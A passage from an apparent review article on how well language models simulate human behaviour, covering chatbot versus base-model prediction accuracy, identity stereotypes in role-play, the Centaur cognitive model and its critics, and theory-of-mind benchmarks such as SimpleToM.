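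The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions trained further. The base model did better in almost every comparison. The average disadvantage, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but the disadvantage for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives averages by subject, from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for language tasks.

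Overconfidence can't fully explain the loss. A chatbot that put too much probability on people's most common response would score badly, but that response would still be its top prediction. Binz and colleagues found that the chatbots' top predictions were also less accurate. Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, didn't help either. It changed predictions of individual responses by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

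These results make edited text unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't rule it out. A base model could still overestimate how rational people are, just less than a chatbot does. To directly test the effect of editing, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on edited and unedited text.

Chatbot training doesn't explain the gamble results either. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their chatbot versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But on 1,001 choices between lotteries much like the gambles in Liu and colleagues' study, the chatbot version did better in 62 of 90 comparisons.

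Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's bias towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. This bias helps when people behave that way, which they do more often in a single simple choice. After several rounds of bargaining, a player may reject a decent offer to punish an earlier insult. In the first round of the bargaining game, the chatbot predicted better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 comparisons and the chatbot in 4.

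For the gambles, the effect of reasoning is clearest because Liu and colleagues tested the same models with and without it. GPT-4o's correlation with rational choice rose from 0.28 to 0.94 with reasoning. Ge and colleagues add that training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main difference between their two groups of models. Asking for more explanation had a less consistent effect. Most conversational models became more rational when asked for a one-sentence reason, but a longer mathematical explanation often made them less rational than the short one did.

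Reasoning doesn't have to make predictions too rational. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) found that a model trained to predict people's choices by reasoning did about as well as models fine-tuned to predict them directly. Reasoning may also make little difference in tasks with no correct answer to calculate. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning was not significantly better on most measures than the older GPT-4.1 without reasoning at predicting where people would first click on a screen.

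The best explanation of the gamble results is therefore that the models could calculate expected values and the prompts encouraged them to. Chatbot training causes a smaller loss of accuracy across many kinds of experiment. Of the three explanations, edited text has the weakest case.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

People's picture of each other also includes stereotypes. Web pages seldom state the writer's race or disability, and when a page mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model asked to speak as a member of a group will therefore often answer as outsiders imagine the group would.

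To test this, the researchers collected written answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities such as White women, millennials and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of each group. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of outsiders imagining them.

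When models were asked what life in America is like for White people, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

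The pattern was weaker for some other questions. When models answered political questions as White people, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in only 15 of 48 comparisons. The researchers found no such pattern when models judged whether messages were offensive. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to the group's own. This supports the explanation based on training text, because writers' names appear with their work more often than their race does.

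Chatbot training may add a different error. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared three base models with their chatbot versions on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models answered as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants, the base models produced differences between groups about 70 per cent as large as the real ones, while the chatbots produced differences about twice as large as the real ones.

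When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the chatbot versions were generally more accurate than the base models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, and its estimates would match the real results if 14 per cent of the answers moved to a different option. A chatbot can therefore have fairly accurate information about a group and still exaggerate when it plays a member of that group.

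Such exaggeration makes people look far more predictable than they are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views account for about 10 per cent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' simulated answers.

A model can overstate the differences between groups without repeating outsiders' mistakes. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing the two. The researchers asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about their own attitudes to environmentally friendly consumption and about those of a typical member of the other party. GPT-4o answered the same questions in the role of each party.

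| Party described | Error in the other party's guesses (standard deviations) | Error in GPT-4o's answers (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| Democrats | 0.24 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o portrayed Republicans as less environmentally minded than they were and Democrats as more so, by about the same amount. When real people estimated the parties' views, they were badly wrong about Republicans and nearly right about Democrats. If GPT-4o had simply learned what each party thinks of the other, its errors should have been similarly uneven. Instead, it seems to have exaggerated the difference between the parties, at least on this subject.

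Newer models don't all have the same stereotypes either. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model played Democrats and Republicans who had read a briefing. On questions about the other party, GPT-5.1's partisans changed their views in the opposite direction from real people, while Gemini's came close to the human result. On questions about their own party, GPT-5.1's partisans moved in the same direction as real people, but too far, and Gemini's moved in the opposite direction. If both models had learned the same picture of partisans from the web, their mistakes should have been more alike.

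## Whether predicting choices amounts to modelling thought

A language model that predicted people's choices accurately, without making people too rational or too loyal to their party, still might not model how they decide. Psychologists have disagreed about this since 2025 because of Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments better than many established theories do. Marcel Binz, who led the work, told BBC Science Focus in *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments* that one way to understand cognition is to build models that can "artificially reproduce whatever is going on in the human mind". His critics think Centaur reproduces only the choices.

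### How Centaur learned from experiments

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues first rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In one experiment, people choose between slot machines B and C, and a transcript might record that someone pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing. Memory tests, gambles and category-learning tasks all have the same format.

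The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on these transcripts. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, about 0.15 per cent as many. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so training rewarded Centaur for predicting which key a person pressed, not the instructions or the outcomes. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

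Centaur estimates

p(next response | instructions, earlier responses and their outcomes).

When the model predicts a participant's fiftieth turn in a game, it therefore has a record of the first 49.

### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have written for particular tasks, such as one that adjusts the estimated value of a slot machine up or down after each reward. The table gives the average loss on people's responses, calculated with natural logarithms. A lower loss means better predictions.

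| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison.

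The cover story test used the two-step task. In Psych-101's version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test added an option to a slot machine game. The last used questions based on an American law school entrance exam to test logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

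Some of the cognitive models were weak baselines. Random guessing among three options gives a loss of about 1.10, so the cognitive model in the third test, at 0.98, did little better than chance. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also points out that psychologists usually fit these models to each individual and then predict the same person's later choices. Testing them on new people puts them at a disadvantage. Centaur's advantage over Llama doesn't depend on these baselines, and it shows that Centaur learned something from fine-tuning that carried over to new people and at least some new tasks.

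### Predicting one choice and producing a whole game

Suppose the left of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 turns and the right one for the next 50. A player presses left 55 times, notices the change and presses right 45 times. The rule "she will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her 99 choices after the first. But a simulated player who followed that rule would press left for the whole game without noticing the change.

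Binz and colleagues accept that producing behaviour is a much stronger test than predicting the next response. To run it, they fed Centaur's own choices back into the transcript in place of a person's. In the two-step task, the simulated players varied as human players do, with some repeating choices that had been rewarded, some planning ahead by considering where each spaceship usually went, and others mixing the two.

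Centaur also played the horizon task, in which players choose between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and players then have either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Its tendency to try the less familiar machine was also similar to people's.

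Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and got a less favourable result. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the cognitive model did, but its simulated players didn't respond to the number of free choices as people do, and they improved less over the game. Players can earn the same average score with different strategies, which could explain part of the disagreement. It doesn't easily explain the conflicting results on exploration, which the two teams measured differently.

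In a game where the better machine changed halfway, Centaur again predicted choices well, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched. Llama without the fine-tuning switched more normally, though the comparison was with a simple learning formula, not human players. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data.

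Namazova and colleagues don't require a simulator to explain anything. They compare the ideal one to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape without modelling how it folds. A simulator of participants could be just as useful to someone planning an experiment, but only if its simulated participants behaved like people from the first turn to the last. By that standard, Centaur is better at predicting choices than at simulating participants.

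### Choices without a task

People often repeat themselves, and a model can use this to predict their choices without modelling their goals. If someone presses the same key as last time on nine turns out of ten, a model that knows only this habit has an expected loss of 0.33, which is lower than Centaur's average. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when they gave it no task, but underperformed in other tasks when they removed the record of earlier choices.

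Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this further at Zhejiang University. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, including one in which people learn which trees grow well in which garden. They changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each turn.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.
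- They removed everything except the keys that the participant had pressed.

With the first two changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it did so on only two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to answer J is a poor test of understanding, however. Centaur's task is to predict what the participant does, and the transcript showed that the participant didn't always press J. A sensible human reader would also have stopped taking the order seriously. Removing the instructions doesn't completely hide the task either, because the remaining text still describes each tree and gives the points the participant would have got for planting it.

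The result with key presses alone is harder to explain away, because nobody can work out what a person has learned about gardens from a string of Is and Js. Beating the cognitive model on those two tasks therefore isn't evidence of a better account of learning. But Centaur did significantly worse after every change than with the original text, so it was also using the task description. People also do tend to repeat their choices, and a formula that ignores this is incomplete.

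### Behaviour that people could not produce

In a digit span test, people hear or see a series of digits and try to repeat it, usually managing about seven. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025), a news report in *Science*, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits. It also gave response times of 1 millisecond, far faster than any person can press a key.

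Psych-101 includes digit span experiments, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than the cognitive model did. Centaur had evidently learned how people perform on lists of ordinary length without having the limited memory that makes people fail. If Binz and colleagues added thousands of transcripts of people failing to repeat 256 digits, Centaur would probably learn to predict failure, but it could still look back at every digit in the text.

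Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur hasn't faced severe enough tests. They add that even if it behaved like a person in every such test, psychologists might learn nothing about why people behave that way. Block's thought experiment about a lookup-table machine supports the same point about conversation.

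Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They mainly argue that a theory of the mind has to describe the mechanisms of thought, and Centaur proposes none. They add that such a theory also rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. Yet if someone invented data with these patterns, the method that produced Centaur could probably fit them too. Centaur's success with human data therefore doesn't explain why human memory works one way and not the other.

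They also argue that if Centaur had predicted badly, this would not have refuted any claim about people, because the fault might have been in the data, the training procedure, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. This is why they call Centaur "not even wrong".

The objection that Centaur could fit almost anything is stronger against the training method than against the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and its card-sorting and digit span results show that these can fail. But those failures refute only Centaur, not any particular idea about the mind. When a formula that updates the value of each slot machine fails, a psychologist at least knows which idea to reconsider.

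A later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), argues that Centaur performs a single task, which is to read the beginning of a story about a participant and continue it, rather than 160 different tasks. In its thought experiment, a demon compares Centaur's procedure in each of the 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments and finds no difference.

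The demon is right that Centaur is more like a reader of the experiment than a participant in it. A person in a reaction test has to see a colour and press a key quickly, while Centaur reads a written record of someone doing this. But the comparison treats every pass through the network as the same procedure, and the network may do quite different calculations for a memory test and a gamble. A reader might also continue a story well by working out what the character is thinking, and whether Centaur does this depends on the calculations inside the network.

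### Brain activity and mental mechanisms

Binz and colleagues used brain scans to look for evidence about Centaur's inner workings. In one dataset, 94 people had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal activity at matching points in the game, then fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region to predict the region's activity from Centaur's. The correlation between predicted and measured activity peaked at about 0.37, which means the predictions accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation. Centaur's activity consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training included no brain data.

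In a second test, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 on average. The researchers mainly wanted to show that fine-tuning hadn't weakened the correlation in an unrelated setting, and it hadn't.

Orr and colleagues object that a brain and a model can respond to the same events without working alike. When a player finds treasure, activity changes in the player's brain and in any model that predicts what the player does next. Centaur might match the scans better than Llama just because it predicts the choices better. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare Centaur with a model that predicted the choices equally well but worked differently.

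Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, propose a way to score how closely a model's mechanism resembles a person's. From theories of the two-step task they derive four requirements, with these weights:

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from each reward during the game | 1/3 | No |
| Plans by combining where a ship goes with what it finds there | 1/3 | No |
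| Keeps earlier events in memory | 1/6 | Yes |
| Has a limited memory, as people do | 1/6 | No |

Centaur's structure score is therefore about 0.17. It scores 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or act, and 0.96 for how well its behaviour matches people's. The overall score gives structure half the weight:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30 per cent, the result stayed between 0.32 and 0.51. The table's first two answers are more questionable. Centaur's parameters don't change during a game, but its predictions do change as rewards enter the transcript, and some would call that learning. Da Pelo and colleagues infer from the network's design that it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Nobody explicitly gave Othello-GPT a board either, but researchers found a representation of one in its internal activity. A similar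 search inside Centaur would be better evidence than its design.

The same team tried to show that general-purpose models can predict people's choices about as well as Centaur. They gave five such models a file about the two-step task and measured losses of 0.54 to 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. But the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on each turn, which human players can't know before they choose. When the researchers removed the outcomes, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. So the comparison doesn't show that a general-purpose model can predict people as well as Centaur from the information the players had.

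Da Pelo and colleagues make a better case about response times. People take longer to decide when several options seem equally good, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty tracked people's response times more closely than Llama's or the cognitive models'. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated entirely from Centaur's predicted choices. Any model that predicted the choices equally well would track response times equally closely, whatever caused the delay in people.

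### A strategy that Centaur helped to find

In their *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and they don't claim that it is already a theory. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz, Rmus and colleagues accept that highly predictive models offer limited insight into mechanisms. Their best answer to the critics is an example of how such a model can improve a theory that people can read.

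The example comes from an experiment in which people judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how often each expert was right when the expert approved only one of the two. One pair looked like this:

| Expert's accuracy | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approves | Rejects |
| 80% | Rejects | Approves |
| 70% | Rejects | Approves |
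| 60% | Approves | Approves |

Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the formula gives to all the choices. A lower score is better. The formula scored 181.7, an improvement on the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5.

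The gap showed that people's choices were more predictable than the formula implied. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula badly. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals, but a more accurate expert had approved it. In the pair above, B has three approvals and A has two, yet the participant chose A.

So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best expert. In a simplified version, the score for product A is

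w × (approvals of A − approvals of B) + (1 − w) × T,

where T is 1 if the best expert prefers A and −1 if the best expert prefers B. If w is 0.4, the score for this pair is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, a slight preference for A. The researchers' revised formula had an AIC of 71.7, which is practically the same as Centaur's.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated the procedure. They gave a reasoning model the formula and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the formula did, and the model rewrote the formula. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. Several of the resulting formulas also gave extra weight to the best expert, so the original discovery probably didn't depend on one researcher's insight.

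Centaur's probabilities showed where the first formula was missing something, but a person or another model had to find the pattern in them to identify what was missing. If there is an explanation here, it is in the revised formula, which specifies what people pay attention to and how they combine it. A psychologist can work out by hand what the formula predicts for a new pair of products.

That makes the formula a possible explanation, but its AIC doesn't show that it is the right one. The critics' complaint about Centaur applies here too, since a formula can fit the choices and be wrong about the process. Instead of averaging, people might each follow the best expert on 60 per cent of occasions and count approvals on the other 40 per cent. They would then choose A slightly more often than B in the pair above, as would people with a weak preference for A.

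A different pair could separate these two accounts. Suppose the best expert approves only A and the other three approve only B. Someone who switches between rules would still choose A 60 per cent of the time. With the same weight as before, the averaging formula gives A a score of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so someone who averages should lean towards B. Tracking which ratings people look at would also help. Readability is valuable mainly because it makes tests like these easy to design, and Centaur could help choose the pairs.

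Katherine Storrs, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Auckland, also had a mixed view, telling *Science* that the Centaur paper makes some unjustified sweeping claims but may prove worthwhile in the long run. Some researchers want only the predictions. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), for instance, applies Centaur to how programmers understand code, because it gives better predictions despite being less interpretable.

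### Credit for predicting, narrating and explaining

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026) proposes settling such disputes by crediting a model with only the strongest claim that its evidence supports. A model earns credit as a predictor if it accurately forecasts new choices, and as a narrator if it writes plausible reasons for those choices. It counts as an explainer only if its account follows what actually produced or shaped the decision. Wang also allows credit for suggesting hypotheses, which DeepSeek-R1 did in the product experiment.

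By this rule, Centaur is a good predictor. It isn't a narrator, because it produces key presses rather than reasons. Wang has no separate category for simulating a whole game, but Namazova and colleagues' results suggest that Wang needs one, since Centaur can predict a player's next move and still play unlike a person.

Wang sets four conditions for calling an account an explanation. Researchers must name what they are explaining, such as a preference, a rule or a habit of attention. They must show that the account does better than a system that merely predicts the choice and then makes up a reason. The evidence must suit the claim, so a claim about attention might need eye-movement data. Finally, the account counts as an explanation only for the task and population they tested.

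Wang applies these conditions to models that predict people's gambles and give "loss aversion" as the reason. Loss aversion means people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. A model could have learned the term from textbooks and attached it to any cautious choice. A better test would present the same payoffs first as gains and then as losses, and check whether people's choices change as loss aversion predicts.

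One objection is that people may be no better than models at explaining their choices. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the option people had chosen, and many gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made. If human explanations can be this unreliable, it may seem unfair to ask more of a model. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's explanations at face value either, and treat them as data that need checking.

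Others hold that accurate prediction is the main aim of science, or that an explanation is good enough if it helps its user. Wang accepts both as reasons to value models, but not to say that a model has found the cause of a decision. Given that the 67-year-old woman missed her flu vaccine, a model could write that she doubted it would work or, just as convincingly, that the clinic's hours didn't suit her. If the health department offered her a Saturday appointment and she still didn't come, the explanation about hours would look much weaker, however well written it was.

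## Whether models that infer beliefs can predict actions from them

Several experiments have found that language models often state correctly what a person knows and then wrongly predict what that person will do. A model that works out the 67-year-old woman's doubts about the flu vaccine may therefore not predict that she will stay away from the clinic, although knowing her doubts ought to help. The finding is also the opposite of what we would expect if text-trained models learned behaviour and not mental states, since they should then be better at predicting what people do than at saying what people think.

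In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The standard test is the false-belief task. In one example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the right answer is that Sally will look where she left it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-old children. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on one version, giving a probability of about 100 per cent to the container that matched the character's belief.

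### Three questions about a can of crisps

In everyday life, nobody announces that Sally has left the room. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, therefore used stories that don't mention what the characters see or notice. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
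- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The collection has 1,147 two-sentence stories about ten kinds of hidden information, such as flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human checkers approved. The checkers had to agree, for example, that someone who didn't know about the mould would probably pay. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 21 models, including some that the researchers added in a later version.

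| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether that was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku did far worse than guessing on the second question. In about three-quarters of the stories, it predicted what someone who knew the hidden fact would do. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a story about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake inside. It predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour could see only a toolbox.

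The format of the stories may encourage this mistake. Writers seldom mention mould unless it is going to matter, so when a story opens with mouldy crisps, someone often finds them. "Mary reports the mould" could therefore be a likely continuation of the text but a poor prediction of what a shopper would do.

The knowledge scores probably overstate how well the models infer what a character knows. The main character never knows the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8 per cent, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1 per cent.

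Stories in matched pairs avoid this problem. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists results for a test that uses such pairs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Both models discussed here had more trouble predicting what characters would do than what they believed. GPT-4 got both versions right for 97 per cent of the stories when asked about beliefs and 79 per cent when asked about actions. An early Claude model scored 81 per cent on beliefs and 27 per cent on actions.

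The third SimpleToM question is harder to interpret because "reasonable" can mean either sensible given what Mary knew or a good thing to do. Buying mouldy crisps is reasonable only in the first sense, and a chatbot trained to be careful may be less likely to approve of it. The low scores on this question are therefore weaker evidence about forecasting than the scores on behaviour.

### What a reminder repairs

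The most effective remedy Gu and colleagues tried was to put the question about knowledge and the model's own answer into the prompt before the question about behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent, Llama 3.1 405B's from 58.2 to 89.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9. This reminder added no facts about the story, so the models could already produce the information they needed but often failed to use it.

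Other prompts helped less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 62.8 per cent and Claude's to 77.2, but slightly lowered Llama's. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed no score by more than about 6 points. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about the toolbox, it still answered wrongly because its reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew about the snake or suspected it was there.

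The reminder also gives the model a hint about which belief matters. In SimpleToM, the first sentence of every story makes the relevant belief obvious. A health department using the same kind of reminder to predict what the 67-year-old woman will do would have to know to ask about her doubts rather than the bus fare or her sister's opinion.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three fairly small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4 per cent on knowledge questions and 28.9 per cent on behaviour questions, though a reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model without a reminder, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

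Giving this model an answered example from the same family of scenarios raised its score on behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score on reasonableness from 26.2 to 14.0. Saxena and colleagues also used a test about how characters' mental states change over several scenes. Even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt, the best of the three models answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so its mistakes there can't all come from failing to identify what the characters thought.

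### Predicting an action and explaining it

If a model has a consistent idea of how mental states lead to actions, the actions it predicts from mental states should be consistent with the mental states it infers from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* with a character called Jason, who stands next to a box and about 50 steps from a basket. Both contain fruit, and Jason has beliefs about which fruit is where and likes or dislikes each kind.

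GPT-4o's predictions of which container Jason would open best matched a rule that combined his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. The researchers then turned the same problem into a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. Within each setting, GPT-4o did not reliably predict an action from the mental states it had inferred from that action.

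Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no single, consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. Their comparison between settings is open to doubt, because waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film may not be the same kind of burden as walking 50 steps. The inconsistency within each setting is harder to dismiss. The study deliberately doesn't use people as the standard, so it doesn't show how consistent they would be. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024.

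### Objections to story tests

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections to testing theory of mind with stories. Small changes to a story can make a model fail. In the psychologist Tomer Ullman's best-known example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. A model that fails in this way may have learned a pattern common to such stories instead of working out what each character can see. People sometimes fail altered versions too, so a failure alone doesn't show how a model reached its earlier answers.

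Another objection is that a model reading a story only observes the characters and doesn't interact with them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a distinction between "literal" theory of mind (predicting behaviour from stated beliefs) and "functional" theory of mind (adapting to a partner). Most tests measure only the literal kind. Sohail and colleagues also raise critics' objection to Centaur, that a model may give the same answers as people without reaching them the same way.

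Sohail and colleagues had models play two games against computer opponents. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players, and GPT-4.1 earned less. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to first predict the employer's move, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, matching the human players.

This looks like the effect of the reminder in SimpleToM, but the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were right less often than chance. So a player can do better in this game without predicting the opponent better, perhaps by becoming less predictable.

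The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that planned ahead to different degrees. Human players' scores fell as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. But GPT-5 had a written record of the previous ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. The opponents were also algorithms, which may be easier to predict than people.

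*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, while Claude Opus 4.1's was 18 points lower. GPT-5 can evidently use beliefs well when they are the explicit goal of a task, but its score of 64.4 per cent on SimpleToM suggests that it often doesn't when a question mentions only behaviour. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in frontier models, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer one of the strongest.

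### Reading a character's belief inside a model

Wrong predictions don't show whether a model failed to represent a belief or represented it without using it. Researchers can look for the belief in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, stories like the one about Noor, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They recorded the activity of each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one.

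They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input:

p(true according to Noor) = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the activity of one head, w and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe could not detect what the character believed from most heads, but a group of heads in the middle layers let it classify new examples with over 80 per cent accuracy. Many more heads carried information about whether the statement was true in the story.

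A probe can find information in a model's internal activity that the model never uses. Someone could estimate the weather from a shop's record of umbrella sales, but that wouldn't show that the till uses the weather in its calculations. Changing the internal activity gives stronger evidence, because if the model's answer then changes as predicted, the activity must have some influence on it.

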